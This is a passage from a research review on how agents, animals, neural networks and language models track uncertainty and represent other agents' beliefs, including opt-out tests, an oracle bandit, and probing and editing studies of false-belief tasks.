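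How widely an agent roams is also a poor guide to whether it is seeking information, even when the agent has an exact posterior. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) simulated agents in a small grid with two food sources, each either full or empty. An agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. One kind of agent tried to keep its future actions as varied as possible and travelled back and forth between the sources, though it had no goal of learning anything. Another, whose objective included reducing ambiguity, mostly stayed near one source, where it could eat and get reliable observations.

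### Animals that decline a test

Psychologists have argued about the same inference in animals for more than twenty years. *Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) describes the basic experiment, which Smith and colleagues ran on macaques. The monkey judges, for example, which of two lines is longer. A correct answer earns a reward and a wrong one leads to a dull time-out, but the monkey can also choose a symbol that skips to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the lines become harder to tell apart. Smith and colleagues concluded that the monkeys were aware of their own uncertainty.

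A monkey could learn to skip hard trials without tracking its own uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a time-out is worth −2 and skipping is worth 0. On average, answering is then better than skipping only for pairs of lines that the monkey judges correctly more than two thirds of the time. A monkey that learned the average reward for each pair would skip the hard ones, whether or not it was sure on that particular trial. Couchman and colleagues showed that the pattern doesn't depend on feedback after each trial, but Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argued that simple reinforcement learning can still explain it.

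Hampton's 2001 experiment made this kind of explanation harder to defend. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay but before a memory test appeared, chose whether to take the test. On some trials it had to take the test. According to Crystal (2019), the monkeys declined more often after long delays, and they did better on tests they had chosen than on forced ones, by a margin that grew with difficulty. Researchers in the field came to regard the design as the gold standard.

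An animal that can decline memory tests might score higher on the tests it chooses than on forced ones without consulting its memory when it chooses. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, which describes a neural network evolved to pass this kind of test, mentions the objection that an animal might decline whenever a picture looks complicated or hard to remember. Suppose a monkey remembers half of the pictures 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. It would score 70% on forced tests, but if it declined every hard-looking picture, it would score 90% on the tests it chose. Comparing chosen and forced tests of the same picture after the same delay would rule out this explanation.

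Carruthers and Williams accept that the monkeys' decisions are flexible and not mere associations, but think that the monkeys estimate how risky each option is without representing their own uncertainty. The behavior of capuchin monkeys fits this account. They made little sensible use of the skip option when a guess between two answers was right half the time, but began to use it sensibly when a choice among six cut the chance of a lucky guess to below 20%. Nicholson and colleagues, including Carruthers and Williams, also gave human adults a version of the monkeys' task and a separate test of how well they judged their own confidence. Performance on the two was almost uncorrelated.

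Le Pelley's objection matters more for the question of belief states. A posterior over the tiger's location is about the tiger, not the agent's own mind, so an agent that works out the risk from the evidence it has just received is tracking uncertainty even if it does not know that it is unsure. An agent that has only learned which stimuli lead to low rewards may not be tracking it.

Overall rates of opting out don't establish that an agent tracks its uncertainty, because a general preference for safe options raises them too. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, treats this bias and metacognition as two traits that evolve together and jointly determine when an animal opts out.

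Some experiments let animals look for the answer instead of skipping the question. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, review studies in which apes could peer into tubes before choosing one that might contain food. They looked more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. When looking took more effort, they made fewer unnecessary looks but kept making the necessary ones, as expected if looking depended on the value of the information. In another study, chimpanzees chose between two boxes and then saw a view of the contents that contradicted their choice. This conflicting evidence led them to peek in from above before choosing again.

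These results also have other possible explanations. An ape with no strong tendency to choose any one tube might look inside by default. Apes that find the first two tubes empty also rarely work out that the food must be in the third, so their looking doesn't follow the remaining uncertainty very closely.

### Opting out in trained networks

An experimenter has more control over a neural network's evidence than over a monkey's. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained a recurrent network on reward alone to judge which way a noisy signal pointed. On a random half of the trials, the network could instead take a sure reward worth 0.7 of the reward for a correct answer, which is the better choice when its chance of being right is below 0.7. Song and colleagues point out that this chance depends on the evidence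 in the particular trial as well as on how hard the stimulus is in general.

A recurrent network in *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* more often chose the sure option instead of judging the motion when the motion was weaker and the viewing time shorter. A network that had only learned to opt out of weak, brief stimuli would do the same without tracking its uncertainty. A stricter test would hold strength and duration fixed and check whether the network chose the sure option more often when noise left the evidence balanced than when it left the evidence clear.

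Language models raise the same problem because the wording of a question can show that it is hard. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses a "Delegate Game" designed to discourage models from relying on such cues. In a variant called the "Pass Game", the models' choices followed the objective difficulty of the questions more closely. Models could do this without any access to their own confidence.

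### Paying for an answer and not using it

In Kuo and colleagues' oracle bandit, an agent gets six pulls on eleven levers. One of the first ten levers gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh, the oracle, gives a tenth of the winning lever's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that lever 3 is the winner. The oracle's average reward is 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the other levers, so an agent that consults it gives up an average of 0.85 on that pull.

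The best plan is to pull the oracle once and the winning lever five times, for an average total of 25.55 before discounting. Without the oracle, the best plan is to try new levers until the agent finds the winner, which averages 14.4. Kuo and colleagues' predictive agent learned the best plan with the oracle. Their reward-only agent also learned to pull the oracle first, but it didn't use the answer consistently. An agent that pulled the oracle, ignored the answer and then searched would average 11.55, less than the 14.4 it would average by searching without the oracle.

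An agent can therefore seek information without using it. Kuo and colleagues suspect that a poor internal representation caused this failure. The reward-only agent's representation did match the posterior poorly, but its policy failed too, so the result doesn't show which failure caused the other.

Pulling the oracle first is also weak evidence of tracked uncertainty. Every episode starts with the same uncertainty, so a fixed habit of beginning with lever 11 would produce the same behavior. A better version of the task would reveal the winning lever at the start of half the episodes. An agent that tracked its uncertainty would then skip the oracle in those episodes and consult it in the rest.

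### Stated beliefs and decisions to stop

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the exact posterior at each turn with the answers an agent said were still possible and with its decision to continue or answer. The agents were three small models that process images and text. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups one at a time. If it lifts cups 1 and 3 and doesn't find the cylinder, cups 2 and 4 each have a probability of one half. Before each action, the agent writes a line listing the answers it considers possible. It is instructed to answer only when the evidence identifies the answer.

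The cups task is one of seven in HiddenGames, which also includes Minesweeper. Pro-Worlds consists of picture puzzles that the agent sees through a small window, with at most 35 moves. In both, the simulator can compute the posterior, and Sin and colleagues counted the evidence as sufficient once the most likely answer's posterior probability reached 95%. RoboQuest, a set of household tasks in simulated kitchens, has no exact posterior, so they checked whether the agent had met all the task's evidence requirements.

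The models often answered while their own line still left the matter open. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the line named several answers, they answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Sin and colleagues then trained them with a reward that compared each action with the choice of a teacher planning from the exact posterior. The reward never read the line. After training, the rate fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%, and the models waited for sufficient evidence far more often:

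| Benchmark | Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 8% | 51% |
| Pro-Worlds | 0.4% | 12% |
| RoboQuest | 36% | 74% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points, almost entirely because the models stopped later. Their lines weren't consistently more accurate than before, each step brought in about as much evidence, and answers based on the same evidence were no better. Stating what is uncertain is evidently a different skill from acting on it, because rewarding the lines alone didn't help. One model trained that way scored 24.6% on HiddenGames, against 24.5% without training.

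In the cups task and similar ones, the trained models answered on 78.5% of the turns where the line they wrote named a single answer too early, and on 78.6% of those where the evidence was sufficient. Their decision to stop followed what they had written even when the evidence didn't support it, as expected if false beliefs lead to premature answers. This is still a correlation, because one internal state could produce both the line and the action. Rewriting the line from "cup 4" to "cups 2, 4" just before the model acts would test whether the line itself affects the action.

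The study also doesn't test memory, because the models received all their past observations and actions at every turn. A line lists possible answers without probabilities, so it can't show whether a model tracks degrees of belief.

### Uncertainty without information seeking

An agent that never seeks information may still be tracking its uncertainty. Suppose the penalty for opening the tiger's door is only 10. After the agent hears the tiger once on the left, the posterior probability that it is there is 0.85, as usual, and opening the right-hand door is worth 7 on average. Hearing it on the left again wouldn't change the agent's choice, and hearing it on the right would only make the two doors equally good. Listening again therefore has no value, and the agent should open the right-hand door at once, despite a 15% chance that the tiger is behind it. The agent should also stop listening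 if the sounds are unrelated to the tiger's location, although it then remains completely unsure.

In Minesweeper, Sin and colleagues' trained models made the opposite error, often continuing to search after their steps had stopped revealing anything. One of them failed to answer in 81 episodes, and in 44 of those its last ten turns added no evidence. It was right to be unsure, but it overestimated what more steps of the same kind would reveal. Seeking information depends on an estimate of what the next observation will reveal, and an agent can get that estimate wrong even if its belief about the present is correct.

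When an agent doesn't ask for information, researchers can make the information easier to get or more reliable, or increase the penalty for a mistake. If the Tiger agent learns that the penalty is back to 100 and then listens again after a single sound, it was tracking something about its uncertainty all along. Some tasks don't allow such a test. The controller that steers towards zero on a line can ignore its variance, so it would behave the same whether or not it stored the variance, and researchers could tell the difference only by examining its memory.

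## Representing what other agents believe, including falsely

An agent that shares its environment with others may also need to work out what they believe. Psychologists test this ability in children with the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a ball in box A and leaves, Anne moves it to box B, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. The right answer is A, where Sally still believes the ball is. Researchers have adapted the task for neural networks, but a network can give the right answer without representing Sally's belief, so a probe that decodes the answer may not be decoding a representation of that belief.

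### Four things a probe might decode

A probe on an observer's memory could recover the state of the world (the ball is in B), Sally's goal (she wants the ball), her next action (she opens A) or her belief (the ball is in A). The hidden cards in the poker records are part of the state of the world.

In most episodes these quantities are correlated. An agent that wants the ball and knows where it is will go there, so a probe that decodes one can often predict the others. The correlation breaks down in less ordinary episodes. If Sally has to fetch a key first, her next action is the same whatever she believes about the ball. If she wanted to avoid the ball, she would go to the other box while holding the same belief.

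### Beliefs about beliefs

Sally's belief depends on her own history of observations and actions, and the observer may have seen only part of that history. For the observer, her belief is therefore a hidden variable like the tiger's position. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a hierarchy of such beliefs. With S for the state of the world and ηᵢ for the history of agent i, the first two levels are

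B⁰ᵢ = p(S | ηᵢ)

B¹ᵢ = p(B⁰ⱼ | ηᵢ)

An agent's zeroth-order belief is its ordinary posterior. Its first-order belief is a probability distribution over another agent's posterior, its second-order belief is a distribution over the other agent's first-order belief, and so on.

Interactive POMDPs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, add models of the other agents, including their beliefs, to the hidden state. The observer then updates a belief over this enlarged state. The exact update is intractable except in small problems, because the observer has to work out how every belief the other agents might hold would change.

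Suppose the observer saw Anne move the ball from A to B, but a pillar hid Sally from view, and the observer assigns a probability of 0.3 to Sally having seen the move. If she saw it, she is sure the ball is in B, and if she missed it, she is still sure it is in A. The observer is then certain that the ball is in B and assigns a probability of 0.7 to Sally believing that it is in A.

The 0.7 measures the observer's uncertainty, not Sally's. The situation would be different if the observer knew that Sally herself was 70% sure of A, perhaps because someone had told her that the ball might have moved. The average of Sally's possible beliefs is the same in both cases, but in the first she opens A 70% of the time, while in the second she always opens A unless she can easily check first.

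Sally's behaviour is evidence about her belief. Suppose she wants the ball, and that agents walk towards A 90% of the time if they believe the ball is there and 10% of the time if they believe it is in B. When she walks towards A, the probability that she believes A rises to

0.7 × 0.9 ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.95

The observer's belief about the ball itself doesn't change. If Sally had no interest in the ball, her walk would reveal nothing about her belief, so the observer needs some idea of her goal to make this inference.

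### What a false-belief test needs

Suppose researchers train a probe to predict which box Sally believes holds a ball. If her belief is true in every training episode, the labels are the same as those for a probe trained to predict where the ball is, so training produces the same probe. High accuracy on further true-belief episodes cannot show whether the probe decodes Sally's belief or the ball's position. Adding a few false-belief episodes doesn't help much, because if Sally is wrong in 10% of episodes, a probe that reads only the ball's position will still be right about her belief 90% of the time. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on false-belief episodes separately.

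Testing such a probe on false beliefs gives a one-sided result. If it outputs A, it has found something other than the ball's position. If it outputs B, the memory may still contain Sally's belief, because the probe's training did not favour decoding her belief over the ball's position. A fairer test would be to train the probe on both true and false beliefs and hold out whole kinds of false-belief episode. For example, Sally could leave the room in the training episodes and stand behind a wall in the test episodes. Keeping false beliefs out of the observer's training is a separate control, which tests whether the observer can handle a situation it has never encountered.

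Cues about what Sally can see need a separate control. If she is out of the room in every false-belief episode, the probe can learn to output the box without the ball whenever she is absent. Episodes in which she leaves and nobody moves the ball would expose this rule, because the probe would output B when the ball is in A and Sally believes it is there.

The last control is a baseline that decodes Sally's belief from a record of what the observer could tell she had observed. If the same kind of probe does as well on this record as on the observer's memory, the memory may contain only the record. In the ball task, the baseline is hard to beat because the answer is where Sally last saw the ball. A task with noisy evidence, such as the Tiger task with a moving tiger, would let researchers distinguish a record of what she heard from the belief she should have formed.

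### An observer network and false beliefs

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained a network, the ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of other agents in grid mazes. One part of the ToMnet summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes, another summarises the current episode so far, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do. The agents had learned by reinforcement learning to reach a subgoal and then collect their preferred object of four. When an agent reached the subgoal, the four objects had a 10% chance of changing places. An agent that saw only the 5×5 block around it could miss this change, but the ToMnet saw the whole maze.

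In a version of the Sally-Anne task, the researchers forced agents past their preferred object to the subgoal. Swapping objects in view made the agents much less likely to turn back to where the preferred object had been, while swapping objects out of view did not affect their next step. The ToMnet predicted both patterns for 40 agents that were not in its training data. However, it did not learn a sharp limit to what agents could see, and it overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

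A ToMnet trained without any swaps made qualitatively identical predictions. This satisfies the strict version of the control, since the training data included no agents acting on outdated beliefs. But the network could still learn from those episodes that agents ignore objects they haven't seen yet and return to objects they saw earlier. Together, these regularities could produce the right prediction after a swap the agent didn't see, with no separate variable for what the agent believes.

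The ToMnet's predictions also depend on its summary of the current episode. Its average loss for predicting the next action of new agents was 0.73 with both summaries. Replacing the current-episode summary with one from a different agent raised the loss to 1.20, worse than the 1.12 of a network with neither summary. But the summary may cover everything relevant about the episode, so this test doesn't isolate belief.

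Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained the ToMnet to predict beliefs directly. They gave each agent an extra output that reported the probability that each object was in each of the 121 cells or absent. The ToMnet learned to predict these reports from behaviour alone, including that agents with a narrower view would more often report false beliefs. The reports came from the same memory as the agent's actions but, as the researchers note, did not cause them. The extra output is in effect a probe trained along with the agent, so the ToMnet learned to predict a probe's output, which may differ from what the agent acts on.

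### Goals decoded from cooperating agents

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, probed agents taking part in a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each. A linear readout from one agent's first hidden layer predicted another agent's final landmark with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. Readouts from the agent's raw observations or second hidden layer were less accurate, and readouts from its actions were close to chance.

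The target here is a goal, or more exactly an outcome. Every agent saw all the landmarks and all the other agents, so none could have a false belief about where anything was. Some of the accuracy may come from the agent's own plan. An agent that knew which landmark it would cover, and that the others would divide the remaining two, could correctly guess another agent's landmark half the time without observing that agent. Matiisen and colleagues don't report results for an untrained network, which would show how much of the improvement over raw observations came from random mixing.

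They controlled for fixed habits by shuffling the agents' roles in every episode. Under the standard training method, one agent covered the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a readout could score well by always giving the same answer. These habits also made the agents trained without shuffling inflexible. When two partners always went to fixed landmarks, one agent completed the task 65% of the time if the remaining landmark was its favourite, but only 3% if it was its least favourite. An agent that read its partners' intentions and acted on them should have done better.

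### Agents trained to model beliefs

Moreno and colleagues trained their agents to form beliefs about another player's beliefs. Each agent learned to predict the belief its own network would have formed from the other player's history, which was available only during training. This target is reasonable if the other player reasons in the same way as the agent, but it would be wrong for a player who saw a ball move and then forgot.

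Their two-player Tiger game shows why a belief about a belief has to be a full distribution. Each time the first player listens, the tiger has a 50% chance of growling, which reveals its door. The second player hears whether the tiger growled but not where the growl came from, and has to guess whether the first player will open a door or listen again. The first player is certain of the tiger's location after a growl, but still thinks each door is equally likely after silence.

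Moreno and colleagues represent her belief by samples from it. One sample is "left" half the time whether she is certain or not, so it can't be used to tell whether she is certain. Ten samples always agree if she is certain but agree only 0.2% of the time if she is at 50–50. As expected, agents that learned from ten samples at a time solved the game, and those that learned from one failed. The game can be solved without samples of her belief, because the rule "she opens a door after a growl" is enough. But the one-sample agents failed because their policy received only the samples.

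In a harder game, two players moved around a grid collecting rocks, papers and scissors, and each had to work out what the other was collecting. Agents with belief models earned more than agents with the same architecture trained on reward alone. Agents with first-order beliefs also beat those with zeroth-order beliefs, but again only when they learned from ten samples. Agents trained to predict the opponent's actions and observations did poorly. This may be because they had to predict whole images, while the belief models had to predict only a hand-picked summary, the number of each item collected. The comparison therefore does not establish that modelling beliefs is better than predicting behaviour.

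More recent work on multi-agent learners mostly concerns goals. In *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh (2025) observe that most multi-agent reinforcement learning treats other agents as part of the environment, and propose that agents infer their teammates' goals instead. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already done this by having an agent use its own policy to infer which goal would explain another's actions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network on labelled intentions, such as picking up an onion in a cooking game. In *Latent Theory of Mind in World Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Leroy-Stone (2026) proposes a world model with a separate component for the teammate, but reports no experiments.

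*BeliefNest* (Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi, 2025) represents false beliefs by giving each agent a simulated copy of the world as that agent believes it to be, with further copies nested inside for what it thinks others believe. In one test, Sally watches the object move, but the observer cannot see where she is standing. The observer's copy of Sally's world therefore stays the same, and the observer predicts that she will open the original box. The design stores one state for each belief and changes it only when the observer sees a reason to, so it cannot record a probability such as 0.7.

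### Beliefs of story characters in language models

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses a design that avoids the main confound. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each version comes with a statement about what the pitcher contains, and the researchers trained linear probes on the model's attention heads to predict whether the statement is true and whether Noor believes it. The two labels agree when Noor sees the swap and disagree when she doesn't.

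Probes could decode whether the statement was true from many attention heads in Mistral-7B. For Noor's belief, most heads gave chance accuracy, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80%. Decoding her belief requires combining two cues, which milk the statement names and whether she saw the swap. "Almond milk" matches her belief only if she saw the swap, and "oat milk" only if she didn't. A linear probe given the two cues separately would stay at 50%, so the network must have combined them, although an untrained network might do some of this by chance. However, the text always states whether Noor saw the swap, so the model never has to work out her line of sight, and the labels don't allow for degrees of belief.

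The researchers then pushed the activations towards "the character believes it, but it is false" while the model answered questions about what characters believed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column counts a story only if the model answered both versions correctly.

| Model and edit | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
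| Mistral-7B, no edit | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no edit | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

For Mistral, the edit nearly doubled the share of stories with both answers right, so it did more than shift the model towards one kind of answer. For DeepSeek, the edit improved the false-belief answers, but the last column barely changed and was slightly below the result for a random direction. The edit may only have made DeepSeek favour the outdated answer, whatever the character had seen.

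*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the probing to models that process images and video, using scenes in a two-dimensional grid. It finds many attention heads from which a linear probe can decode the character's belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that representations of others' beliefs improve with model size and instruction tuning. It adds that these representations shift when irrelevant details of the prompt change, whereas the representation of what is true is fairly stable. A probe that works with one wording may therefore fail with another.

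### Tracking two interacting agents

The closest match to exact posteriors comes from networks that only predict sequences. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences produced by two automata, each with two or three hidden states and each receiving the other's output as input. "Belief" here means the ideal observer's posterior over those states, which Moreno and colleagues would call a zeroth-order belief. The automata have no beliefs about the world, so the experiment has no equivalent of Sally's false belief.

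If the hidden states of the two automata start out independent, they remain independent given the outputs, so an observer who sees both outputs can track the automata separately. In the main experiment, tracking them separately reduces the number of dimensions needed from 11 to 5. Linear probes recovered both posteriors from the trained transformer with an R² of at least 0.992. With the roles of the automata swapped, the R² was at least 0.83 before training, so a large part of the score comes from the reservoir effect or its equivalent in a transformer. Training still reduced the remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280.

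The paper's strongest evidence is its patching test. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the posterior for one automaton with the posterior from a different sequence and left the other automaton's posterior unchanged. They then compared the transformer's next prediction with what Bayes' rule gives for that combination. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching Bayes' rule exactly. Edits that moved the posterior only part of the way also had the right effect. As in Rayworld, editing along the probe's directions worked less well, and the researchers had to fit a separate map from posteriors to activations.

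The researchers edited the posterior after the last layer, so the test shows that the output depends on the decoded posterior, but not that the network uses it to compute the next posterior. The test also failed for some pairs that included a different kind of automaton. In one case, editing one automaton's posterior moved the prediction further from the target, and the researchers don't yet know why.

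An observer who can't see one of the outputs can no longer track the two automata separately. In another experiment, hiding one output raised the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the exact posterior from 8 to 22. The ball's location and Sally's belief can also be impossible to track separately. Suppose the observer thinks there is only a 50% chance that Anne moved the ball, and still a 30% chance that Sally saw the move if it happened. Then the probability that the ball is in B is 50%, and the probability that Sally believes it is in A is 85%. Treating these as independent gives a 50% chance that her belief is false. The correct figure is 35%, because she can't be wrong if the ball never moved. Two separate probes could recover both probabilities correctly and miss this connection, so a probe for the joint distribution is also needed.

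### Predicting behaviour without representing belief

Most successes on false-belief tasks could come from predicting behaviour directly. The rule "agents go to where they last saw the object they want" is enough to pass the Sally-Anne task, and it makes no reference to belief. Such a rule could reasonably be called a belief, like the count of hearings in the Tiger task, if it gave the right result for any goal and any source of evidence. A rule that works for only one goal and one source does not meet that condition, and testing new combinations of goals and sources can reveal the failure. The table shows which box an observer should expect Sally to open when the ball has moved from A to B.

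| Situation | Predicting from where the ball is | "She goes where she last saw it" | Predicting from her belief and goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the ball, saw the move | B | B | B |
| Wants the ball, missed the move | B | A | A |
| Wants the empty box, missed the move | A | A | B |
| Wants the ball, missed the move but heard about it | B | A | B |

The third row is the most useful, because only an observer that combines her belief with her goal gets it right. The observer should learn about the new goal from episodes in which her beliefs are true, so that it can't memorise the answer. None of the multi-agent experiments above includes such a test.

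Researchers can also probe for Sally's belief when it has no effect on her behaviour, such as while she is fetching the key. An observer that predicts only her next action does not need to track her belief at that point, but one that predicts further ahead does.

Editing the observer's memory would give stronger evidence. If an experimenter changes the component for Sally's belief from A to B, the observer's predictions should change for both of her goals, while an observer that wants the ball for itself should still go to B. Zhu and colleagues have done part of this test. Using the direction they found with questions about belief also raised Mistral's accuracy on what a character with a false belief would do from 30% to 40%, and the share of stories with both versions right from 26% to 33%. The effect is modest, but it shows that the direction affects more than one type of question.
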